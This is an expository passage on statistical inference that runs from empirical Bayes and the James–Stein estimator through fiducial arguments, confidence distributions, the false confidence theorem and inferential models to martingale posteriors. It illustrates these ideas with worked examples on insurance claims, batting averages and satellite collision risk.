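Suppose that the number of claims a customer makes in a year, x, follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events that occur independently. If the customer's accident rate is θ, the probability of x claims is

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{-\theta}\,\theta^x}{x!}$$

Let g be the distribution of θ among all the customers. The probability that a randomly chosen customer makes x claims is then $f(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, g(\theta)\, d\theta$. With g as the prior, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior mean

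$$E[\theta \mid x] = \frac{1}{f(x)} \int \theta\; \frac{e^{-\theta}\,\theta^x}{x!}\; g(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Since $\theta \cdot \theta^x/x!$ equals $(x+1)\,\theta^{x+1}/(x+1)!$, the integral is (x + 1) f(x + 1). Therefore

$$E[\theta \mid x] = (x+1)\,\frac{f(x+1)}{f(x)}$$

The prior g no longer appears in the formula, which contains only f. The insurer can estimate f by counting how many customers made each number of claims. Robbins showed that for any fixed x, the resulting estimate converges to the right answer as the number of customers grows, whatever g is.

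The table applies the formula to one year of claims at a European car insurer with 9,461 policyholders. (It leaves out the one person who made seven claims.)

| Claims this year | Policyholders | Expected next year, by Robbins's formula | Expected next year, with a fitted gamma prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
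| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

For someone with no claims, the estimate is 1 × 1,317/7,840, or 0.168. For someone with one claim, it is 2 × 239/1,317, or 0.363. An insurer that used only each person's own record would predict 0 and 1, respectively. Most people with one claim are fairly safe drivers who had bad luck, and the insurer can work this out without specifying a prior.

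Robbins's formula becomes unreliable further down the table. Under any prior, people with more claims have a posterior mean at least as high as people with fewer, so no prior could produce 6.00 for five claims and 1.75 for six. Each of these estimates depends on a group of only four people. The estimates in the last column avoid this problem because they are calculated by assuming that g belongs to the gamma family, a set of distributions for positive quantities, and choosing the member that makes the observed counts most probable. The posterior mean is then about 0.234 × (x + 0.70), which rises smoothly with x. Unlike Robbins's formula, this method requires an assumption about the shape of g.

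The prior is harder to eliminate for some likelihoods. If x is the number of successes in r trials, the same algebra gives a formula that requires the frequencies of successes in r + 1 trials, which were not observed. Robbins therefore dropped one trial from each set and estimated what a Bayesian who knew g would conclude from the remaining r − 1.

### The James–Stein estimator

For a measurement y with a normal error of variance 1, there is a similar formula, which Robbins credits to M. C. K. Tweedie:

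$$E[\theta \mid y] = y + \frac{d}{dy} \ln f(y)$$

Here f is the density of the measurements across all the problems. If the unknown means come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A, the measurements are normal with mean 0 and variance A + 1. The logarithm of their density then has slope −y/(A + 1), and

$$E[\theta \mid y] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{A+1}\right) y$$

With A = 1, this halves each measurement, just as the standard normal prior turned 1.5 into 0.75.

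Someone who doesn't know A can estimate it from the measurements. If S is the sum of the N squared measurements, then (N − 2)/S has an expected value of exactly 1/(A + 1). Substituting it gives the James–Stein estimator:

$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{N-2}{S}\right) y_i$$

Bradley Efron's chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* calculates how much not knowing A increases the error. With ten means and A = 1, the expected total squared error is 10 for the raw measurements, 5 for a Bayesian who knows A, and 6 for the James–Stein estimator.

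Those figures assume that the means come from the normal prior. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved, without assuming any prior, that with three or more means their estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true means are. This makes the raw measurements inadmissible, which shocked statisticians because they had relied on them for more than a century.

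In 1973 Efron and Carl Morris proved the theorem by first assuming a normal prior and then removing it. A reader's comment on *Stein's Paradox* calls their proof "stunningly beautiful". The idea is as follows. Let R(θ) be the estimator's expected total squared error when the true means are fixed at θ. By symmetry, R depends on the means only through the sum of their squares, and so does the right-hand side of

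$$R(\theta) = N - (N-2)^2\, E_\theta\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\right]$$

Averaging either side over a normal prior with variance A gives N − (N − 2)/(A + 1). Two different functions of the sum of squares can't have the same average for every A, so the two sides are equal for every θ. The right-hand side is always below N, so the error is too. The prior is needed only to prove the equation and doesn't appear in it.

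The equation also gives the size of the improvement. For 100 means whose squares add up to 100, as in Stein's flat-prior example, the expected error falls from 100 to about 51. For three means of 0, 0 and 10, it falls by only about 0.3%, because S is large.

### Batting averages and infection rates

Efron and Morris wrote *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975) to show that the improvement could be large in practice. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that it wouldn't exceed 10%. His skepticism is surprising, because he had used similar ideas himself. According to *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (Fienberg, 2011), Tukey led a team that forecast US elections for NBC in the 1960s. They combined early returns with past results in what was effectively a hierarchical model (explained below), and Tukey called this "borrowing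 strength".

Efron and Morris took 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. They transformed the early averages so that each had a variance close to 1, then used a version of the James–Stein estimator that shrinks toward the group's average instead of toward zero, which requires at least four means. It moved each player's average 79% of the way to the group's. The total squared error was 5.01, compared with 17.56 for the players' own early averages, and the James–Stein prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

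Roberto Clemente had the highest early average, .400. The estimator predicted .290, and he then hit .346. Thurman Munson began with .178, and the estimator predicted .244, but he then hit .316. Clemente's early hits raise the prediction for Munson, even though the two batted independently, because they raise the group's average, which is the estimated center of the prior.

Efron and Morris also looked at toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. Sample sizes differed between cities, so the method shrank the less certain rates more. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more cases than expected, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Its estimated excess fell to 3.5%, which moved it from first to twelfth. A health ministry that sent help to the cities with the highest raw rates could be responding mostly to noise.

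### Lindley's objection and the hierarchical reply

The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley remarked that "there is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian". A Bayesian fixes the prior before using the data, whereas an empirical Bayesian uses each measurement twice, first to estimate the prior and then in the likelihood.

Using the data twice can go badly wrong, as it does with the single measurement of 1.5. The normal prior that makes this measurement most probable has mean 1.5 and variance 0, so the posterior puts all its probability on θ = 1.5. With thousands of parallel problems, each measurement has little influence on the estimated prior, so using it twice does little harm. Lindley's objection is still correct in principle, because the result isn't a posterior for any prior that the analyst held beforehand.

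A Bayesian can avoid using the data twice by treating the prior itself as unknown. In the resulting hierarchical model, a top-level distribution Π generates a prior g, g generates the unknowns, and the unknowns generate the data. Bayes' theorem then applies to all the levels at once. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a property of such models that answers Lindley directly. The posterior mean for problem i can be computed by averaging g given only the data from the other problems, then using that average as the prior for problem i, so that each observation enters its own estimate only once, when Bayes' theorem is applied to that problem's data.

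Gelman, commenting on an article by Efron, writes that the work of Lindley and Adrian Smith in 1972, and of many others, has incorporated empirical Bayes into hierarchical Bayes, which he regards as part of a coherent theory. On this view, estimating the prior and plugging it in is a shortcut to a fully Bayesian answer, and it works well when the data determine g so closely that Π hardly matters.

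But the analyst has to supply Π. A reviewer of Fienberg's article suggested that a hierarchical model isn't really Bayesian unless it has a prior at the top level. Fienberg replied that this ignores history, because Bayesians had used such structures decades before others appreciated them. He may be right about who had the idea first, but the reviewer's distinction matters for the calculation. Without a prior at the top level, the analyst has to plug in an estimate of g, and Lindley's objection applies again.

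### Random effects

Frequentists use the same structure in random-effects models. In such a model of the baseball data, each player's ability is a random draw from a population whose mean and variance are fixed, unknown constants. The best prediction of a player's ability is then the posterior mean under a prior with that mean and variance. A frequentist can accept the prior g, like the 1% in the screening example, because it describes a frequency, in this case how abilities vary among players.

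Norm Matloff, a statistician who says he is "100%" frequentist for anything that affects the public, takes this view in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis* (2025). "Empirical Bayes is fine," he writes. He objects to priors that express feelings, which nobody can check against data. If earlier data justify a prior, he considers the analysis frequentist. Another participant asked why justifying a prior would make an analysis frequentist, and the insurance example suggests an answer. The insurer's g is a fact about its customers, and the insurer would learn more about g by observing more of them.

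This argument doesn't extend to Π. The insurer has one population of customers and no data on how such populations vary, so it can't estimate Π as a frequency. Matloff makes the same distinction for medical tests. He accepts using Bayes' theorem with a known disease rate, or trying it with several possible rates, but says that modeling the rate with a distribution makes the analysis subjective. By this standard, the plug-in method is acceptable but the hierarchical one isn't, even when the two give nearly the same estimates.

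The James–Stein theorem doesn't need g to be a frequency either, because it applies to any fixed list of means, even if they weren't drawn from a population. Efron notes that in such cases the prior may be only a "motivational device". Robbins wanted to reserve the name "empirical Bayes" for problems with a genuine prior, and Efron admits that he and Morris "hijacked" it for estimators like James and Stein's.

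Whether the method needs a prior depends on the claim. A claim about the total error for a fixed list of means doesn't need one, but a claim that Clemente's true average has a 95% probability of lying in a certain range requires a distribution for his ability. In *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, Efron (2019) similarly distinguishes "oracle Bayes", which shows the method in its most frequentist form, from "finite Bayes inference", which he calls fundamentally Bayesian.

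### Intervals that treat the estimated prior as known

Suppose the measurement of 1.5 comes with N = 10 others, from the same normal population with mean 0, whose squares add up to 16. They give 8/16, or one half, as the estimate of 1/(A + 1). Plugging this into the posterior gives the same 95% interval as the standard normal prior, (−0.64, 2.14). But this interval treats A as known, although the analyst has only ten measurements to estimate it from. Efron's chapter corrects the posterior variance to

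$$\hat B + \frac{2}{N-2}\,\Big[\,y\,(1-\hat B)\Big]^2, \qquad \hat B = 1 - \frac{N-2}{S}$$

where S is the sum of squares of the N other measurements. The posterior variance would be $\hat B$ if the estimate of A were exactly right, and the added term allows for uncertainty about how far to shrink. In the example, the variance rises from 0.50 to 0.64 and the interval widens to (−0.82, 2.32). With 100 other measurements and the same $\hat B$, the correction would hardly matter.

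The added term grows with the distance from the center of the prior, so it matters most for unusual cases. With the chapter's values for the baseball data, the corrected interval for a player as far above the average as Clemente is about 57% wider than the uncorrected one.

Maximum likelihood theory can justify this correction by giving the error in the estimate of A. A hierarchical model with a flat prior on A + 1 from zero to infinity gives exactly the same mean and variance. The chapter calls this prior "impossible" because it allows A, a variance, to be negative. A frequentist and an objective Bayesian can therefore agree on the corrected interval even if neither accepts the other's argument for it.

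Coverage would vary from problem to problem even with the right prior, much as it did across counties in Yu and Hoff's radon simulation.

### Too few problems

With few parallel problems, the estimated prior can be absurd. Suppose there are five means and the true A is 1. In about 9% of samples, S is less than N − 2, and the James–Stein formula multiplies every measurement by a negative number, so a positive measurement gets a negative estimate. The usual remedy is to replace the negative factor with zero, which lowers the expected total error. But this amounts to estimating that the means don't vary at all, and an interval that treats that estimate as exact has zero width.

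A hierarchical model avoids this by averaging over the values of A that are consistent with the data. But when there are few problems, the data provide little information about A, and the answer depends heavily on the top-level prior. The 1/τ² prior in the previous section is a bad choice at this level because it gives an improper posterior.

### Which problems belong together

The James–Stein theorem holds even for unrelated means, but it covers only the total error. In a simulation in Efron's chapter, nine means lay between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth was 4. Shrinking the estimates lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but nearly doubled the error for the tenth mean, from 1.08 to 2.04. If the ten means were the effects of ten drugs, the method would be least accurate for the most effective drug.

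Baseball fans knew in 1970 that Clemente was an exceptional hitter and would not have grouped him with 17 ordinary players. Efron and Morris tried limiting how far an estimate can move from a player's own average. Their milder limit raised Clemente's prediction from .290 to .334 and slightly reduced the total error, to about 4.5. But it made Munson's prediction worse, because his early average was misleading and the limit does not distinguish truly unusual players from those who only had an unusual start.

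The analyst can also use what they know about how the problems differ. Efron's chapter gives the example of kidney function, which declines with age, so each person's score can shrink toward the value expected at their age instead of the average for everyone.

Grouping can also be controversial for reasons outside statistics. Fienberg describes a dispute over the 1980 US census, which had missed more people in some groups than in others. Eugene Ericksen and Joseph Kadane proposed correcting the counts with a Bayesian regression model. David Freedman and William Navidi objected, partly because data from one state would change another state's population figure. Some people at the Census Bureau also opposed the proposal, although their colleagues had used James–Stein methods to make estimates for small areas. For 1990, the bureau proposed a frequentist method with a similar structure, which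 required a sample about ten times as large. Fienberg considers the objection about state boundaries legal rather than statistical, because frequentists now commonly borrow strength across areas too.

### Neural networks trained on invented priors

In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) used small transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to do empirical Bayes. They generated many random priors, drew 512 Poisson rates from each, and drew a count from each rate. They trained the networks to predict the rates from the counts, then tested them on real data without further training.

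They compared the networks with Robbins's formula and with a method that estimates g by finding the distribution, of any shape, that makes the counts most probable. The table shows how much each method reduced the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) compared with using the raw counts:

| Prediction | Robbins's formula | Most probable g | 24-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey players' goals next season | −31% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
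| Baseball batters' hits in the rest of the season | −33% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Word counts in the rest of a book | −5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Robbins's formula did worse than the raw counts in every case, as one might expect from the bottom of the insurance table. The networks' advantage over the most probable g was small, and for the hockey players and the books it could have been due to chance. But the networks were almost 100 times faster.

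Cannella and colleagues explain why a network trained on invented priors can work for a real one. The invented priors are drawn from a top-level distribution Π, and a network that minimises squared error on the resulting data learns to approximate the posterior mean in that hierarchical model. Π does not have to represent anyone's beliefs. In their simplest version, each prior drawn from Π puts random weights on a few possible rates chosen at random between 0 and a known maximum.

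They measure performance by regret, which is the extra expected squared error compared with someone who knows the true g. They prove that, for n counts and any g on the allowed range, the exact posterior mean under this Π has a regret of at most

$$C\,\frac{\log^3 n}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}$$

where C depends on the maximum rate and on a constant in the definition of Π. This is within a factor of log n of the lowest possible worst-case regret. The proof relies on the fact that, as counts accumulate, the posterior concentrates on priors that predict the counts in nearly the same way as the true g. The theorem is about the exact posterior mean, and Cannella and colleagues use experiments to check that the networks come close to it.

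They also compare the two methods by admissibility, a frequentist standard. The hierarchical posterior mean is admissible for every Π except one that puts all its mass on a rate of zero. The estimate that plugs in the most probable g is inadmissible when the maximum rate is a whole number of at least 3. So in this problem, the fully Bayesian reply to Lindley has an advantage that doesn't depend on accepting Lindley's principles.

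The networks' behavior does depend on the size of the sets they were trained on. A network trained on sets of 512 counts and then given 2,048 behaves roughly like a Bayesian who raises the likelihood to the power of one quarter. It still predicts well, but it learns about g as if it had only 512 counts, so its regret eventually stops falling as the sets grow.

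## Distributions for an unknown quantity computed without a prior

Empirical Bayes estimates a prior from many parallel problems, so it cannot be used with a single measurement. An analyst with only one measurement may still want a distribution for θ, and in 1930 Fisher proposed a way to compute one from the measurement and the model alone.

### Fisher's fiducial argument

In the running example, the measurement is the unknown mean plus an error, so Y = θ + Z, where Z follows the standard normal distribution. If Y is observed to be 1.5, then θ = 1.5 − Z. Fisher still treated Z as standard normal after the observation, which gives θ a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 1. He called this a fiducial distribution, meaning one founded on trust. Its middle 95% is (−0.46, 3.46), and it gives θ a 93% probability of being positive.

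The algebra is beyond dispute, but trust is needed for the step that the statistician Arthur Dempster called "continue to regard", according to Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*. This step leaves the distribution of Z unchanged after the measurement, whereas a Bayesian would usually revise it. With the standard normal prior and a result of 1.5, the error Z was probably positive, and its revised distribution has mean 0.75 and variance 0.5. The measurement carries no information about its own error only if the prior is flat.

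Fisher thus arrived at the same distribution as the posterior from a flat prior, but without using a prior. Liu (2026) explains in *Inferential Models* that Fisher rejected Bayesian answers based on arbitrary priors but still wanted probability statements about the case at hand. The Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage called Fisher's argument an attempt "to make the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian egg".

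### Discrete data and several parameters

The argument works only if each value of the error corresponds to exactly one value of the parameter, which isn't true for counts. Suppose 10 trials produce no successes, and a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 generates the count, with zero successes whenever U is below $(1-p)^{10}$. If U was 0.5, p could be anything from 0 to 0.067. Each value of U gives a range for p, so the argument doesn't lead to a single distribution.

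There can also be more errors than unknowns. Liu's example is the correlation ρ between two normal variables with known means and variances. The data reduce to two sums of squares. The first, $S_1$, is an error $U_1$ multiplied by 1 + ρ, and the second, $S_2$, is a separate error $U_2$ multiplied by 1 − ρ. The two errors are independent and have a known distribution. Eliminating ρ gives

$$\frac{S_1}{U_1} + \frac{S_2}{U_2} = 2$$

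After seeing the sums, the analyst knows that the two errors satisfy this equation and so can no longer treat them as independent. Liu points out that the analyst can't validly condition on the equation, because it lacks the required form.

With several parameters, the argument can give a distribution that is misleading for some questions. For Stein's 100 means, it gives the same distribution as the flat prior, which put the sum of the squared means near 300 when it was 100. The intervals for the separate means have the right coverage, but an interval for the sum of squares does not if it is computed by combining the 100 distributions by the ordinary rules of probability.

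### Confidence distributions

In 1941 Neyman reinterpreted fiducial limits as the endpoints of confidence intervals. Many statisticians now follow him and speak of confidence distributions. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (Schweder and Hjort, 2002) defines one through a function C(ψ) of the parameter ψ and the data. For given data, C usually rises from 0 to 1 as ψ increases. Over repeated samples, its value at the true ψ must be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true ψ then lies below the point where C reaches 0.95 in exactly 95% of samples, and the same holds for every other percentage.

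Their first example is a single waiting time t from an exponential distribution with mean ψ. To test whether the mean is as low as ψ, a statistician calculates the probability of waiting longer than t, and this P-value is the confidence distribution:

$$C(\psi) = \Pr\nolimits_\psi(T > t) = e^{-t/\psi}$$

After a wait of 10 minutes, the median of C is 14.4 minutes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 395 minutes.

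Jeffreys' prior gave a posterior probability with the same formula as C. Dividing the density of C, $t\psi^{-2}e^{-t/\psi}$, by the likelihood, $\psi^{-1}e^{-t/\psi}$, gives a result proportional to 1/ψ, which is Jeffreys' prior. Being able to recover the prior this way doesn't mean that Schweder and Hjort used it. They insist that C distributes confidence and not probability, and their guarantee covers only the intervals that C defines.

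Sometimes a confidence distribution doesn't reach 1. Economists who estimated the ratio of two regression coefficients for Norway got a 95% interval covering the entire range from zero to infinity. Objective Bayesians consider such intervals absurd. Schweder and Hjort reply that the confidence distribution for these data rises only from 0.025 to 0.962, so no informative statement can have more than 93.7% confidence. They would report that limit instead of the uninformative 95% interval.

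### Past data as a "prior likelihood"

Suppose a second wait lasts 20 minutes. A Bayesian would use the first posterior as the new prior. Schweder and Hjort instead go back to the likelihood of the first wait, which they call a prior likelihood, and multiply it by the likelihood of the second. The product depends on the data only through the total of 30 minutes, and the new confidence distribution is

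$$C(\psi) = \left(1 + \frac{30}{\psi}\right) e^{-30/\psi}$$

The 95% interval shrinks to between 5.4 and 124 minutes. Someone with no earlier data starts from a flat likelihood. Unlike a flat prior, it stays flat however one expresses the parameter, because a likelihood isn't a density.

Treating the first confidence distribution as a prior would give the same answer in this example, but not in general, because a confidence distribution doesn't determine the likelihood behind it. Schweder and Hjort show this with a confidence distribution that is uniform between 0.4 and 0.8. It could come from a measurement with uniform error, which has a flat likelihood over that range. In a second model, the likelihood rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8, and in a third, it peaks at 0.6 and falls to zero at both ends. A frequentist who wants to add new data must know which model applies, whereas a Bayesian with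 a uniform prior needs to know nothing more.

This requirement matters when the earlier information comes from experts. Schweder and Hjort reanalyzed a Bayesian study of bowhead whales off Alaska, which put three priors on a model with only two free parameters. The study didn't say what kind of estimate each prior came from, so they assumed a normally distributed one to convert the priors to likelihoods. Their median for the number of whales in 1848 was about 13,000, compared with 14,300 in the Bayesian analysis. They acknowledge that if a distribution comes from judgment, its likelihood is perhaps better seen as a penalty, like the one in ridge regression.

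They also warn that distributions for several parameters at once are difficult. In later work, quoted in *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021), they write that joint confidence distributions "should not be sought". The 2021 paper illustrates the danger with the ratio of two normal means, where a false hypothesis almost always gets a probability close to 1.

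### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, prove that this kind of failure affects every method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density. Let $Q_Y$ be the distribution computed from data Y. For any true value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that doesn't contain θ for which

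$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta\{\,Q_Y(A) \ge 1-\alpha\,\} \;\ge\; p$$

So there is always a false hypothesis that the method will very often call very probable.

*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) explains that, in the proof, A is everything outside a small neighborhood of the true value. Suppose the true value of θ is 2. A normal density with variance 1 is never higher than 0.4, so the fiducial distribution gives the interval from 1.95 to 2.05 a probability of at most 4%. The false hypothesis that θ lies outside this interval therefore gets a probability of at least 96%, whatever the measurement.

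Satellite operators ask a question of exactly this form. They want to know whether the distance between two objects will be less than their combined radius, and the hypothesis that it won't be covers everything outside a small disc. Without a practical case like this, the interval example might be dismissed as a trick, since nobody would ask about that interval without knowing the answer. The theorem establishes only that such hypotheses exist, and *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) accepts that this alone may not be a serious concern.

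Operators estimate the two orbits from tracking data, put a normal distribution around the estimated positions at closest approach, and calculate the probability inside the disc. The table assumes a combined radius of 10 meters and equal errors in both directions:

| Standard deviation of the tracking error | Collision probability if the estimated miss distance is 50 m | Highest collision probability for any estimate |
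|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.001% | 39% |
| 20 m | 0.6% | 12% |
| 35 m | 1.5% | 4% |
| 100 m | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 500 m | 0.02% | 0.02% |

At first, larger tracking errors raise the probability of a collision, because a collision becomes compatible with the data. Errors beyond about 35 meters lower it, because the distribution spreads over so large an area that little of it falls inside the disc. Noisier tracking then seems to make the satellites safer, an effect engineers call probability dilution.

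The last column shows the false confidence. With errors of 500 meters, the computed collision probability cannot exceed 0.02%, even if the satellites are heading straight for each other. A group at NASA's Goddard center treats a probability above 0.044% as high risk. In this example, once the errors exceed about 340 meters, no tracking data could put the probability above that threshold.

A Bayesian can defend the calculation. If the true offsets between passing objects are spread evenly over the area that the tracking error covers, about 0.02% of the encounters with that probability end in a collision. Balch and colleagues care about a different rate, the share of impending collisions that the operator detects, which here is zero. The two rates differ in the same way as the chance of illness after a positive test and the test's sensitivity. They propose moving the satellite whenever a confidence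 region for the offset overlaps the disc. With a 95% region, this rule detects at least 95% of impending collisions. But with 500-meter errors it requires a maneuver whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 1.2 kilometers, and nearly all of those maneuvers would be unnecessary.

The theorem doesn't make every probability suspect. In the running example, the fiducial probability that θ is at most some fixed value is a one-sided P-value, which rarely misleads. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) proves that a class of such one-sided hypotheses is safe in certain models. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) finds that the affected hypotheses are roughly the complements of convex sets. These include the hypothesis that no collision will occur and the hypothesis that Stein's sum of squares is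 large.

*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) offers another defense of confidence distributions. It argues that the theorem doesn't apply to a confidence distribution built directly for the miss distance, because that distribution has a lump of probability at zero and so its density isn't bounded. With an estimated miss distance of 50 meters and errors of 500 meters, the lump holds 99.5% of the probability. This removes the false confidence in safety, but an operator could hardly read it as a 99.5% probability of a direct hit.

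### Plausibility instead of probability

Martin draws the more radical conclusion from the theorem that an analyst without prior information shouldn't try to give each hypothesis a single probability. He and Liu developed inferential models, which give each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability.

In the version that Martin now recommends, each candidate θ gets a plausibility. The analyst first measures how well θ fits the data by the relative likelihood R(y, θ), which is the likelihood of θ divided by the largest likelihood that any value attains. The plausibility of θ is the probability, if θ is true, of data that fit it no better than the observed data do:

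$$\pi_y(\theta) = \Pr\nolimits_\theta\{R(Y,\theta) \le R(y,\theta)\}$$

For a single normal measurement, $R(y,\theta) = e^{-(y-\theta)^2/2}$, so a worse fit means a larger distance between y and θ. The plausibility of θ = 0 is the probability that a standard normal variable is at least 1.5 away from zero, which is 0.13, the ordinary two-sided P-value. The plausibility of θ = 1.5 is 1.

The upper probability of a hypothesis is the highest plausibility of any value in it. Its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation. For the measurement of 1.5, this gives:

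| Hypothesis | Fiducial probability | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| θ is above 0 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1 |
| θ is above 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 |
| θ is between −0.46 and 3.46 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| θ is not between 1.95 and 2.05 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 1 |

The last row shows the hypothesis that caused trouble before. The fiducial distribution strongly supports this hypothesis, but the hypothesis has a lower probability of only 0.35 because values near 2 fit the data well. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to addition. Ordinary probabilities add up, so a hypothesis can become very probable just because it contains many values that are each merely compatible with the data. An upper probability is instead a maximum over the values in the hypothesis,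 so the size of the set doesn't matter.

For the satellites with an estimated miss distance of 50 meters, the plausibility of a collision rises from 0.03% with errors of 10 meters to 99.7% with errors of 500 meters. The 99.7% means that the data do almost nothing to rule out a collision. It doesn't mean that a collision is likely, because the lower probability of a collision is zero.

Liu describes an earlier construction that shows how the method departs from Fisher's. The analyst tries to predict the one value of Z that actually occurred, rather than transferring the distribution of Z to θ. The prediction is a random interval from −|Z′| to |Z′|, where Z′ is a new standard normal draw. Each interval gives a range for θ, from 1.5 − |Z′| to 1.5 + |Z′|. The share of these ranges that contain 0 is again 0.13. The analyst calculates probabilities only for the error, whose distribution is known,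 and then transfers the results to θ.

### The guarantee and its price

If θ is the true value, its plausibility is at most α in at most a fraction α of samples, because it is a P-value. Any true hypothesis contains the true value, so its upper probability is at least that high. It follows that

$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta\{\text{some true hypothesis has upper probability} \le \alpha\} \;\le\; \alpha$$

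Equivalently, the chance that any false hypothesis has a lower probability of at least 1 − α is at most α. This bound holds for all hypotheses at once, including those the analyst thinks of only after seeing the data. The values with plausibility of at least 0.05 form a 95% confidence interval, here (−0.46, 3.46).

The most obvious drawback is imprecision. A lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.62 are little help to someone deciding whether to act as if θ is above 2. Martin interprets the two numbers as prices. The analyst would sell a bet on the hypothesis for 0.62 or more, would pay nothing for it, and would refuse to trade in between. Trading at these prices does not expose the analyst to a sure loss. The classical betting argument for a single probability assumes that people will buy and sell at the same price, and Martin thinks that someone with no prior information has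 no reason to agree to that.

The intervals can also become too wide when the question concerns only one feature of several parameters. Taking the highest plausibility over all the other unknowns preserves the guarantee but is often very conservative. Martin gets narrower intervals by ranking values of that feature directly, though this works less well when there are many other unknowns. Computation is also difficult. Martin (2025), in *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference*, says the usual approach simulates data sets separately for every candidate value on a fine grid, and proposes a faster approximation.

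The guarantee doesn't determine which model to use either. Raner (2026), in *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections*, compares several valid models for five exponential waiting times by the expected length of their confidence intervals, combined over all levels. By this measure, the relative likelihood model's intervals are 8.7% longer than the best model's, and those from another reasonable choice are 60% longer. To choose among such models, Raner suggests averaging over a "design measure" that specifies where short intervals matter most. Like the prior in Pratt's intervals, the design measure affects the intervals' length but not their coverage.

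A frequentist might object that this only renames the P-value. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (Martin, 2026) acknowledges that the same curve has other names, such as significance functions and confidence curves, but Martin adds a set of rules for reasoning with it. He has also proved that for any test or confidence procedure with guaranteed error rates, some valid inferential model does at least as well. He takes this to mean that frequentists already use such models. It also means that a frequentist who only wants tests and intervals can keep the old procedures and lose nothing.

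Bayesians object that uncertainty should be described by a single probability distribution. Martin agrees when there is genuine prior information. For those who insist on a single distribution even without it, he chooses one in his 2026 paper that gives each confidence region a probability equal to its confidence level. In the running example, this is the normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 1, the same one Fisher started from. Martin says it keeps some of the full model's reliability but cannot keep all of it, because the false confidence theorem applies to it too.

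### De Finetti's theorem

The methods so far start from a model with a parameter. Bruno de Finetti thought that people should assign probabilities only to things they can observe, and he asked what follows if they do. His theorem concerns an endless sequence of outcomes, each a success or a failure, that someone regards as exchangeable, so that their order doesn't matter. As Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, state it, there must then be a distribution F for which any particular series of n outcomes with s successes has probability

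$$\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\, dF(\theta)$$

Here θ is the long-run proportion of successes. The formula is the likelihood averaged over a prior, although the person stated only predictions.

Laplace's rule of succession gives the next trial a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding after s successes in n trials. Under this rule, a success followed by a failure has probability 1/2 × 1/3, and so does a failure followed by a success. Multiplying out longer series shows that the order of successes and failures never affects the probability, and that the probabilities fit the formula when F is flat between 0 and 1. Someone who always follows the rule therefore has the same prior as Thomas Bayes, even if they never mention θ.

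### Martingale posteriors

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn this idea into a method of inference. They argue that people are uncertain about θ because they haven't seen all the data, and that they could calculate θ if they had every future measurement. An analyst can therefore simulate the missing measurements one at a time, using a rule that predicts each one from all the measurements before it, and compute θ from the completed data. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for θ.

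With the predictions of an ordinary Bayesian, this reproduces the posterior, by a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. In the running example with the standard normal prior, the posterior mean after the first measurement is 0.75. After N measurements, the next simulated one moves the posterior mean by a random amount with mean zero and variance 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). The total variance of all these moves is

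$$\frac{1}{2\cdot 3} + \frac{1}{3\cdot 4} + \frac{1}{4\cdot 5} + \cdots = \frac12$$

The limit therefore has the same mean (0.75) and variance (0.5) as the posterior. The posterior mean is a martingale, like the e-values earlier, so under mild conditions the simulated estimates converge.

Fong and colleagues then let the analyst choose the prediction rule without deriving it from a prior and a likelihood. The main advantages they see are that predictions concern things people can observe, whereas parameters may have no meaning outside the model, and that the simulations can be faster than the usual Bayesian computations in complicated problems.

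Such a method may still have a prior, depending on the prediction rule. If the predictions are exchangeable, they correspond to a prior by de Finetti's theorem. For example, the analyst might predict the next measurement with a normal distribution whose mean is the average of the N measurements so far and whose variance is 1 + 1/N. A flat prior gives the same predictions, and the simulation produces the fiducial distribution, with mean 1.5 and variance 1.

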